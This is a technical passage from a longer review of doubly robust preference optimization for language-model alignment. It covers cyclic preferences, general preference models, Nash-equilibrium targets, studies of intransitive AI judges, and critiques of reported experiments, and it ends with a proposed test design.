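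Suppose the only feature in the cyclic example marks whether a response is A. A beats B 80% of the time and C 20% of the time, and the log contains both pairs equally often, so the fitted model predicts 50% for every comparison. For a target policy with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the weights are ⅓ for A and 2 for both B and C. These weights depend only on the feature, so the direct method's estimate of 0.50 is correct. For a policy that always answers C, the weights are 0, 0 and 5, which differ between B and C even though the feature is the same for both. The direct method still gives 0.50, but the true value is 0.62. With the right propensities, the doubly robust correction would add the missing 0.12.

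Training tends to move the policy's importance weights out of the span of the features. Under a KL penalty with μ as the anchor, the policy that maximizes the fitted reward has weights proportional to exp(θ · φ(x, y)/β). While these exponents are small, the weights are nearly linear in the features, so the bias is small. With a low β, the policy moves far from the anchor and the weights are no longer close to linear. A neural reward model has the same limitation. If training reaches an exact optimum without a penalty on the last layer, the residuals average to zero when weighted by that layer's features, but the importance weight of a long response need not be linear in those features.

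### General preference models

A developer can also replace the Bradley–Terry model with one that can represent cycles. The simplest kind takes both responses as input and outputs a probability, but ranking K responses then takes on the order of K² evaluations, and the output can depend on which response comes first. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang et al.) avoids both problems with a general preference model (GPM), which computes a vector v(y) for each response separately and sets the log-odds that y beats z to an antisymmetric product of the two vectors. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the log-odds, so the probabilities that y beats z and that z beats y always sum to 1, as DRPO requires.

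With two-dimensional vectors, the log-odds is the product of the vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle between them. If the vectors for A, B and C are spaced 120° apart and each has a squared length of 1.6, each response has a log-odds of 1.39 over the next, which reproduces the 80% cycle. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case v(y) = (r(y), 1). Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with 2k dimensions can represent any set of preferences among k responses.

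In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) study a response that beats every member of a cycle. Two-dimensional vectors cannot represent such a response for the cycle above. The cycle's three vectors sum to zero, so a fourth response's log-odds against them must also sum to zero, and so they cannot all be positive. More dimensions allow it for this cycle, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed dimension, some cycle has no vector that represents such a response. Their hybrid reward-cyclic model (HRC) adds an ordinary reward gap to the antisymmetric product, so a response with a high enough reward can beat every member of a cycle without changing the cycle.

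Zhang and colleagues tested GPM on preference cycles they built from UltraFeedback's separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness, switching criteria from one pair to the next. GPM correctly predicted 100% of the comparisons in all four test sets, while a Bradley–Terry reward correctly predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. No single reward can get more than two of the three pairs in a three-response cycle right, so the Bradley–Terry reward could score at most 67% on such cycles. The result confirms that GPM can learn cycles, but these cycles came from an artificial rule, and the test reused the training prompts with different pairs.

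On RewardBench, a test set for reward models, GPM raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and from 90.6% to 91.9% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Huang and colleagues report that HRC beat both alternatives on the newer RewardBench 2, for example by 1.23% with the same Gemma model, and did particularly well in the ties category. Neither benchmark was designed to measure cycles, so the extra flexibility may help for other reasons.

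Better preference prediction didn't clearly produce better policies. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for three rounds using preference models of two sizes and two training algorithms, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. In all four comparisons, GPM gave a higher final win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than the Bradley–Terry reward but a lower length-adjusted win rate. With the smaller preference model and an existing self-play algorithm, the raw win rate was 45.6% for GPM and 42.1% for Bradley–Terry, while the length-adjusted rate was 36.1% for GPM and 40.0% for Bradley–Terry. GPM's responses were also about 17% longer.

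Zhang and colleagues' own training algorithm also differs from DRPO in its target, maximizing average log-odds instead of the win rate. As with the log-odds scores discussed earlier, correct propensities alone would therefore not make a corrected estimate consistent.

### Nash equilibrium as the target

The way to avoid choosing an opponent is to prepare for all of them. Munos and colleagues' best policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time, solves

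maximize over π the minimum over π′ of the probability that π beats π′.

This policy is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete for the rater's preference. An equilibrium always exists if policies can randomize over a finite set of responses. For the 80% cycle, the equilibrium policy chooses each response with probability ⅓ and wins exactly half its comparisons against any policy.

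The equilibrium policy is safe, but another policy can win more often against a particular opponent. Against the opponent that answers A 60% of the time, the equilibrium policy wins 50% of comparisons, while always answering C would win 62%. In an uneven cycle, the equilibrium can also favour a response that one would not expect from any single comparison. If A beats B 90% of the time and the other two links of the cycle are 60% each, the equilibrium policy answers C two-thirds of the time.

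Many algorithms look for such an equilibrium by self-play, training the policy against its current or earlier versions. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average of their policies over T rounds approaches an equilibrium of the log-odds game at a rate of 1/√T, if every update can reach its exact optimum. They use the average because individual policies can keep cycling. Huang and colleagues' algorithm starts with the reward part of the preferences and gradually introduces the cyclic part. Xu and colleagues distinguish DRPO from this line of work because it aims to estimate a win rate efficiently from logged data rather than to compute an equilibrium.

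A Bradley–Terry outcome model does fail under a cycle when the target is a Nash policy. The cancellation in the earlier table works only for averages over μ, whereas the Nash target takes a minimum over π′, which covers every opponent. The fitted reward ranks C highest, so the model's equilibrium policy always answers C, and B beats that policy 80% of the time. No amount of data from the same log changes this. The developer needs either a preference model that is accurate for individual pairs or weights that adjust both responses at once.

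In principle, the formula with pair propensities gives a doubly robust estimate of the probability that one fixed policy beats another. But when neither policy generated the logged data, the weight is a product of two ratios, which can increase the estimate's variance. Minimizing over opponents also tends to select those whose win rates the estimate overstates. A guarantee for the equilibrium would have to hold uniformly over pairs of policies, but DRPO's theorem covers only one policy against a fixed opponent.

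### How common cycles are

Theory alone can make majority cycles look rare or nearly certain, depending on the number of responses. If three raters each rank three responses at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that when raters rank n responses at random, the probability of a cycle somewhere among them approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. It gives a bound of the same form for a model in which some responses are more popular than others. Random rankings are an extreme assumption, though, and a cycle among poor responses needn't affect the best policy.

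Most measurements of intransitivity come from AI judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare the outputs of three language models at a time on AlpacaEval's instructions, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, with the highest rate when all three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 21% to 23% in every condition. Xu, Ruis and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 Turbo could hardly tell the outputs apart, which fits the 25% rate of cycles that three independent coin flips would produce.

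Most of these cycles disappeared when results were averaged over prompts. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Xu, Ruis and colleagues found no cycles among the overall win rates of 20 models, though a few appeared when they showed the judge each pair of responses in only one random order. The choice of opponent still changed the ranking, because win rates can violate a Bradley–Terry model without forming a cycle. Cycles within a prompt matter more for training, because the policy chooses among responses to one prompt at a time.

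*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found less intransitivity with a stronger judge, GPT-4o, than with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. But when judges ranked pairs directly, reasoning step by step made them more intransitive, though also more accurate.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked whether noise around a single ordering could explain such inconsistencies. They had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four tasks: the populations of US cities, the half-lives of isotopes, the funniness of jokes, and whom to sacrifice to a runaway car. They presented every pair to each model in both orders and under four wordings. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the violations of strong stochastic transitivity were larger than any single ordering with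 any increasing link would produce. The violations remained significant when the wording and presentation order were fixed.

This is evidence against Kallus's assumption as well as against Bradley–Terry, at least for AI raters. It is weaker evidence of cycles, because preferences can violate strong stochastic transitivity while the majority order stays consistent, as in the original A, B, C example. The violations can also be infrequent. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared city populations, 5.7% of all triplets violated the condition, compared with 13.8% of those that included Denver, whose size the model judged inconsistently.

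Chawla and colleagues attribute the violations to a mixture of internally consistent orderings. On the car dilemmas, their model split existing human judgments into three components. The first, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women, much as Gemma 4 31B did. The second, with 26%, favored doctors, executives and other high-status people, and the third, with 15%, was unrelated to Gemma 4 31B's ordering. Allowing several orderings often improved predictions for pairs left out of the fit, with the largest gains on the dilemmas and half-lives. However, Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could produce the same pattern, and they have no independent check that the components are real.

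These studies don't establish how often cycles occur when human raters compare chatbot responses. Typical preference data can't be used to estimate this either. Detecting a cycle requires at least three responses to the same prompt, labels on all three pairs, and enough repeated labels to distinguish a real 60% majority from chance. A dataset with one labelled pair per prompt contains no information about cycles within a prompt, whatever its size.

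## What experiments with doubly robust alignment have shown

Xu and colleagues checked DRPO's win-rate estimator on synthetic film reviews, where they could compute the true win rate, and used DRPO to train small language models on two public preference datasets. The film review results support double robustness when the labels come from a Bradley–Terry model. On the public datasets, DRPO did well against other training methods, but the comparisons don't show that double robustness was the reason. Neither experiment tested a Bradley–Terry preference model on labels known to be intransitive.

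### Film reviews with known preferences

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 25,000 IMDb reviews and had them write two continuations of each prompt, which was the first five words of a review. The reward was a sentiment classifier's log-odds that a text is positive. They used a Bradley–Terry model to convert the difference in reward between the two continuations into a preference probability, and drew the preference labels from these probabilities. They trained a new policy on the labels with DPO and estimated its win rate against the fine-tuned model. For a 125-million-parameter model, the true win rate was 0.681.

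The correct preference model was the one that generated the labels, and the wrong one returned a random number between 0 and 1. The correct reference policy was the fine-tuned model that wrote the responses, and the wrong one was that model before fine-tuning. The table gives the mean squared error for different numbers of labelled pairs with a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

| Preference model | Reference policy | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
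|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.0022 | 0.0012 | 0.0007 | 0.0004 |
| wrong | right | 0.0249 | 0.0188 | 0.0168 | 0.0166 |
| right | wrong | 0.0669 | 0.0214 | 0.0134 | 0.0084 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.2652 | 0.0693 | 0.0433 | 0.0460 |

At 3,000 pairs, the typical error in the win rate was 0.02 when the preference model and reference policy were both correct, 0.13 when only the preference model was wrong, 0.09 when only the reference policy was wrong, and 0.21 when both were wrong, so having one of them correct clearly helped. Results for the smaller model, averaged over 500 simulations, showed the same pattern, and when both were wrong, the error barely fell beyond 800 pairs.

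The first and third rows match the theory. The error is roughly proportional to 1/n at every sample size when both parts are right, and from 1,000 pairs on when only the reference policy is wrong.

In the second row, the reference policy is correct, so the error should also go to zero, but it falls by only 1% between 2,000 and 3,000 pairs. If the variance is inversely proportional to the number of pairs, the row's four values fit an error that levels off at about 0.014. Taking the square root gives a permanent error of about 0.12 in the win rate.

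Clipping is a likely cause of the permanent shortfall in the second row. Xu and colleagues capped the importance weights at 100 with the right reference policy and at 40 with the wrong one. Capped weights cause no bias if the preference model is right, and the error in the third row, where it is right, does keep falling. In the second row, the preference model is random and predicts 0.5 on average, so the estimate depends on the weights. If the 7-billion-parameter policy's true win rate was also near 0.68, the correction had to add 0.18, and a shortfall of 0.12 means that it added only 0.06.

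A cap of 100 can have such a large effect. The average of log w over the target policy's responses is its KL divergence from the sampling policy, and log 100 is about 4.6. If the DPO-trained policy's divergence was well above 4.6, most of its typical responses would have had weights above the cap. The paper doesn't report the divergence or the share of weights that were clipped. Even without a cap, a dataset of 3,000 pairs might lack the rare responses that account for most of the total weight, and most runs would then show a similar shortfall.

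A developer can check for clipping and missing responses by averaging the weights over the log. The average of correct, unclipped weights approaches 1 as the log grows, so an average of 0.4 would suggest that one or both problems had removed about 60% of the target policy's probability. Raising the cap would then help tell the two apart.

In the experiment, the correction also increased the error when the preference model was exact. The direct method's mean squared error on 500 pairs can't exceed 0.0005 in that case, because each record's direct estimate lies between 0 and 1. Adding the correction raised the error to 0.0022 with the right weights and to 0.0669 with the wrong ones. A developer with an excellent preference model and poor propensities may therefore do better without the correction, even though both estimators are consistent.

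Random noise is also an unusual kind of wrong preference model because it favours no response, so its direct estimate is about 0.5 for every policy. A misspecified Bradley–Terry reward makes systematic errors and can give the wrong response a high probability of being preferred. Correct weights remove both kinds of error as the sample grows, but capped weights may not. The experiment therefore confirms that double robustness holds as derived, but it doesn't show how well DRPO handles the Bradley–Terry failure that motivates it. The correct preference model and reference policy were also exact, whereas a developer usually has to estimate both.

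### Training on summaries and dialogues

Xu and colleagues trained policies on two tasks. In the first, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model summarized Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The open-source project CleanRL had already fine-tuned this model and trained a matching reward model. In the second, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 learned from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues. Xu and colleagues trained the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reward models for this task themselves, using both chosen and rejected responses for the SFT model.

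The experiments used DRPO with two preference models. DRPO-BT used the same Bradley–Terry reward as PPO, while DRPO-GPM used the general preference model of Zhang and colleagues, which can represent cyclic preferences. To keep the comparison fair, neither version used a stronger base model or extra data.

GPT-4o-mini compared the responses in random order. On TL;DR, both versions of DRPO beat PPO and DPO by a wide margin. On HH, DRPO-GPM did best, while DRPO-BT did about as well as DPO and beat PPO in 57% of comparisons. These rankings held at lower sampling temperatures, which make responses less random, although on TL;DR DPO improved and PPO got worse.

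Xu and colleagues also compared DRPO with seven variants of DPO. On TL;DR, they measured how often DRPO-BT beat each one. For HH, they tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2 with its default judge. They replaced the standard opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, with the SFT model because the trained models rarely beat GPT-4 Turbo. The last column gives each variant's own length-adjusted win rate against the SFT model.

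| Variant | Difference from DPO | DRPO-BT's win rate against it, TL;DR | Its win rate against SFT, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | drops the reference policy | 57.5% | 75.9% |
| cDPO | smooths the labels | 63.5% | 85.1% |
| rDPO | corrects for a known rate of flipped labels | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| RSO | resamples responses before training | 69.5% | 80.6% |
| Dr. DPO | guards against worst-case noise | 72.5% | 92.2% |
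| CPO | drops the reference policy | 90.0% | 73.6% |
| IPO | uses a squared loss | 98.5% | 78.3% |

(CPO here is contrastive preference optimization, unrelated to the causal method of Lin and colleagues.)

DRPO-BT won all seven comparisons on TL;DR. Every win rate is a multiple of 0.5%, which would be consistent with 200 test posts per comparison. If so, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, and the win over ORPO is only just distinguishable from a tie.

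On AlpacaEval 2, DRPO-GPM came third among the eight methods other than plain DPO that learned from preferences. Xu and colleagues' conference slides report a length-adjusted win rate of 86.4% for DRPO-GPM and 83.9% for DPO. The unadjusted rates were 84.8% and 84.1%, a difference of about six of the benchmark's 805 instructions. Dr. DPO did considerably better than both, with 90.9%.

Xu and colleagues suggest that flipped labels in HH explain why Dr. DPO did so well, and that a noise-aware preference model would improve DRPO. But uniformly random flips don't change which policy has the highest win rate. If a random fifth of the labels are flipped, a true win rate of 68% appears as 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.68 = 61%, and all differences between policies shrink to 60% of their size. The KL penalty then has more weight relative to these differences, which a developer can offset by lowering β. Flips that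 depend on the response are more harmful because they can change how the policies rank.

### Other explanations for the gains

Much of DRPO's advantage over DPO may come from fresh sampling, because DPO learns only from the logged responses, while DRPO also learns from new ones at every training step. A direct method without importance weights would also benefit from fresh sampling. The reported comparisons don't include one, although removing the correction from DRPO's loss would be enough to create it.

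DRPO-BT's 57% win rate over PPO on HH may be due to its different objective, since both methods sample fresh responses and used the same reward model. Raising a response's fitted reward from 5 to 10 increases PPO's objective by 5, but against a logged response with reward 0, it raises the predicted win rate only from 99.3% to 99.995%. A policy that maximizes win rate therefore gains little from extreme rewards. This may matter on HH, where PPO tended to exploit overconfident reward models by repeating high-reward words.

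The correction could still have helped, but not in the form that the theorem covers. DRPO clipped the weights to between 0.04 and 2.5, a range that Xu and colleagues call "fairly casual", but the true ratios for long responses can lie far outside it. With clipping this heavy, the correction is better understood as an extra training signal from the human labels. It raises the probability of a logged response that won more often than the preference model predicted, and lowers it for one that won less often.

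The TL;DR experiment is meant to test a misspecified reference policy, because CleanRL trained the SFT model on a filtered subset of the data. DRPO uses this same model to compute its weights, so its guarantee would hold only if the preference model is correct, and nobody knows whether the Bradley–Terry reward is correct. The DRPO paper also cites the source of the TL;DR labels as an example of a dataset with responses from several models. Such pairs violate the assumption that both responses are drawn independently from one policy.

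The results for the DPO variants don't clearly support the reference policy as the explanation either. Neither ORPO nor CPO uses one, yet ORPO was DRPO's closest competitor on TL;DR, while CPO lost to DRPO 90% of the time. IPO lost 98.5% of the time even though, as Xu and colleagues note, it maximizes the same total preference as DRPO in the limit. Such a lopsided result may have more to do with training settings, since Xu and colleagues tuned PPO's penalty on both tasks but mostly ran DPO and its variants with default settings. They also didn't compare the methods at equal KL divergence from the anchor.

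On HH, DRPO-GPM beat DRPO-BT. Both used the same training algorithm, so the gap comes from their different preference models rather than from double robustness.

The judge's instructions matter too. The TL;DR prompt instructed GPT-4o-mini to prefer the shorter summary if it was clear and kept the main idea, which is not necessarily what the original raters wanted. The judge could also overlook mistakes. In one published example, the post's author describes searching for a fellow student for about two weeks, but DRPO-GPM's summary gives the time as four weeks. The judge preferred this summary for its clarity and didn't mention the error.

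### Doubly robust rewards from user behaviour

Wang and colleagues ran a second set of experiments, on reward models that learn from simulated copying of single responses. Besides the plain doubly robust loss, which didn't reliably help, they tested a multi-task version and a stabilized version, both from research on recommender systems. Every method trained a small network on top of a fixed reward model based on Llama 3. The table shows how much of the variance in true preferences each method explained.

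| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.8% | 14.6% | 55.4% |
| Weighting | 5.5% | 14.8% | 59.1% |
| Doubly robust, plain | 10.3% | 23.1% | 50.1% |
| Doubly robust, multi-task | 12.9% | 32.0% | 68.8% |
| Doubly robust, stabilized | 17.9% | 36.5% | 69.5% |
| ImplicitRM | 31.1% | 52.1% | 78.7% |

The stabilized version beat the uncorrected model on all three datasets, even though it also treated every uncopied response as disliked. The performance of doubly robust methods therefore depends heavily on implementation, as it did in Kang and Schafer's simulations. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the plain version had a lower average absolute error than the uncorrected model (0.19 against 0.29) but explained less variance, which means it made more very large errors. Extreme weights could cause these.

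The gains also appeared in policy training. Wang and colleagues used the reward models from PKU-SafeRLHF to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with GRPO, and used DeepSeek-V3.2 to score its safety. On HarmBench, which tests responses to harmful requests, the safety score was 0.838 with the uncorrected reward, 0.885 with the stabilized doubly robust reward and 0.926 with their own method, ImplicitRM.

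ImplicitRM isn't doubly robust. Its proof of unbiasedness requires the correct probability of each combination of liking a response and acting on it, and these probabilities depend on both its preference model and its model of user behaviour. The data alone can't separate preference from behaviour. If 80% of users like a response and a quarter of those copy it, the copying rate is 20%, the same as if 40% like it and half of those copy it. ImplicitRM has to rely on the structure of its networks to tell such cases apart. On UltraFeedback, its lead over the uncorrected model in explained variance also shrank when users acted more often, from about 65 percentage points when 10% of liked responses led to an action to about 10 points when 90% did.

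### Later work on robust preference tuning

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey from a statistical perspective, places DRPO among methods that learn directly from comparisons instead of from rewards. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) compare the properties of RW-DPO, their method for noisy labels, with those of DPO and seven robust alternatives. The comparison doesn't include DRPO, so it doesn't show how the two approaches to robustness differ in practice.

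RW-DPO also weights records, but it does so to account for unreliable labels, not to correct for how the responses entered the data. The algorithm estimates a reliability between 0 and 1 for each record together with the policy. At 1 it uses the label as given, at 0.5 it ignores the label, and at 0 it reverses it. Most records keep a value of exactly 1, and the algorithm lowers the reliability only of labels that clearly conflict with the current policy.

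In tests with 10% to 30% of labels flipped, RW-DPO's win rate didn't fall as the share of flips grew. It was higher than that of DPO trained on clean labels, so at least part of the advantage must come from something other than correcting for the flips.

When preferences are intransitive, this approach could discard real opinions. In the earlier cycle where raters seldom compared C with A, the Bradley–Terry fit favoured A over C although most raters preferred C, so the majority's labels would look unreliable. DRPO instead uses the disagreement between the labels and the fit as a residual to correct the win rate.

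Even when the Bradley–Terry model holds, a single label is weak evidence of whether someone flipped it. Luo and colleagues prove that, if flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, the best possible test is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the true reward gap. For a gap of 1, that is 27%. Every flip among n records can be recovered if all gaps exceed log n by some fixed percentage. With 10,000 records, this means gaps above 9.2, or one response being preferred at least 99.99% of the time in each comparison.

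### An experiment for the missing case

The main case to test combines correct propensities with a Bradley–Terry preference model that is wrong because the labels are intransitive. A sufficiently flexible Bradley–Terry model fit to the original log correctly predicts win rates against the sampling policy, even when preferences form a cycle. The experiment should therefore fit the preference model to pairs from another distribution and keep a fit to the original log as a control.

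The earlier 80% cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, gives the expected results. The sampling policy is also the opponent, and it again produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The target policy produces them with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and its true win rate is 0.584. The wrong propensities are 1/3 for each response.

| Preference model | Direct method | Doubly robust, right weights | Right weights, capped at 2.5 | Wrong weights |
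|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, fitted to equally common pairs | 0.500 | 0.584 | 0.548 | 0.550 |
| Bradley–Terry, fitted to the log | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.584 |
| True preferences | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.584 |

With 10,000 pairs, the uncapped estimate in the first row has a standard error of about 0.005, small enough to distinguish these values easily.

The IMDb setup needs only one change to test this with a language model. A researcher could keep the sentiment reward r and add a cyclic term to the log-odds that y beats z:

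r(y) − r(z) + γ × [a(y) b(z) − b(y) a(z)].

Here a and b are two other classifier scores, such as formality and attention to plot, each shifted to average zero. At γ = 0, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, as in the original experiment. Raising γ makes the preferences more cyclic, while their true probabilities remain known. The responses should be short, perhaps 20 tokens, and sampled from the full output distribution of a model with known probabilities, so that coverage holds and most weights stay moderate. The researcher should vary the cap and the number of pairs, and report the average weight, bias and variance.

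A test of policy training should compare three versions of DRPO with the same preference model, number of fresh responses and KL divergence from the anchor. One would have no correction, another would use the correct weights with a high cap, and the third would shuffle those weights among the records. The known preferences would replace the language-model judge. If double robustness explains DRPO's gains, the version with the correct weights should beat the other two when γ is large and the preference model is trained on other pairs. If the shuffled weights do just as well, the correction helps only because it uses the labels again to train the policy.
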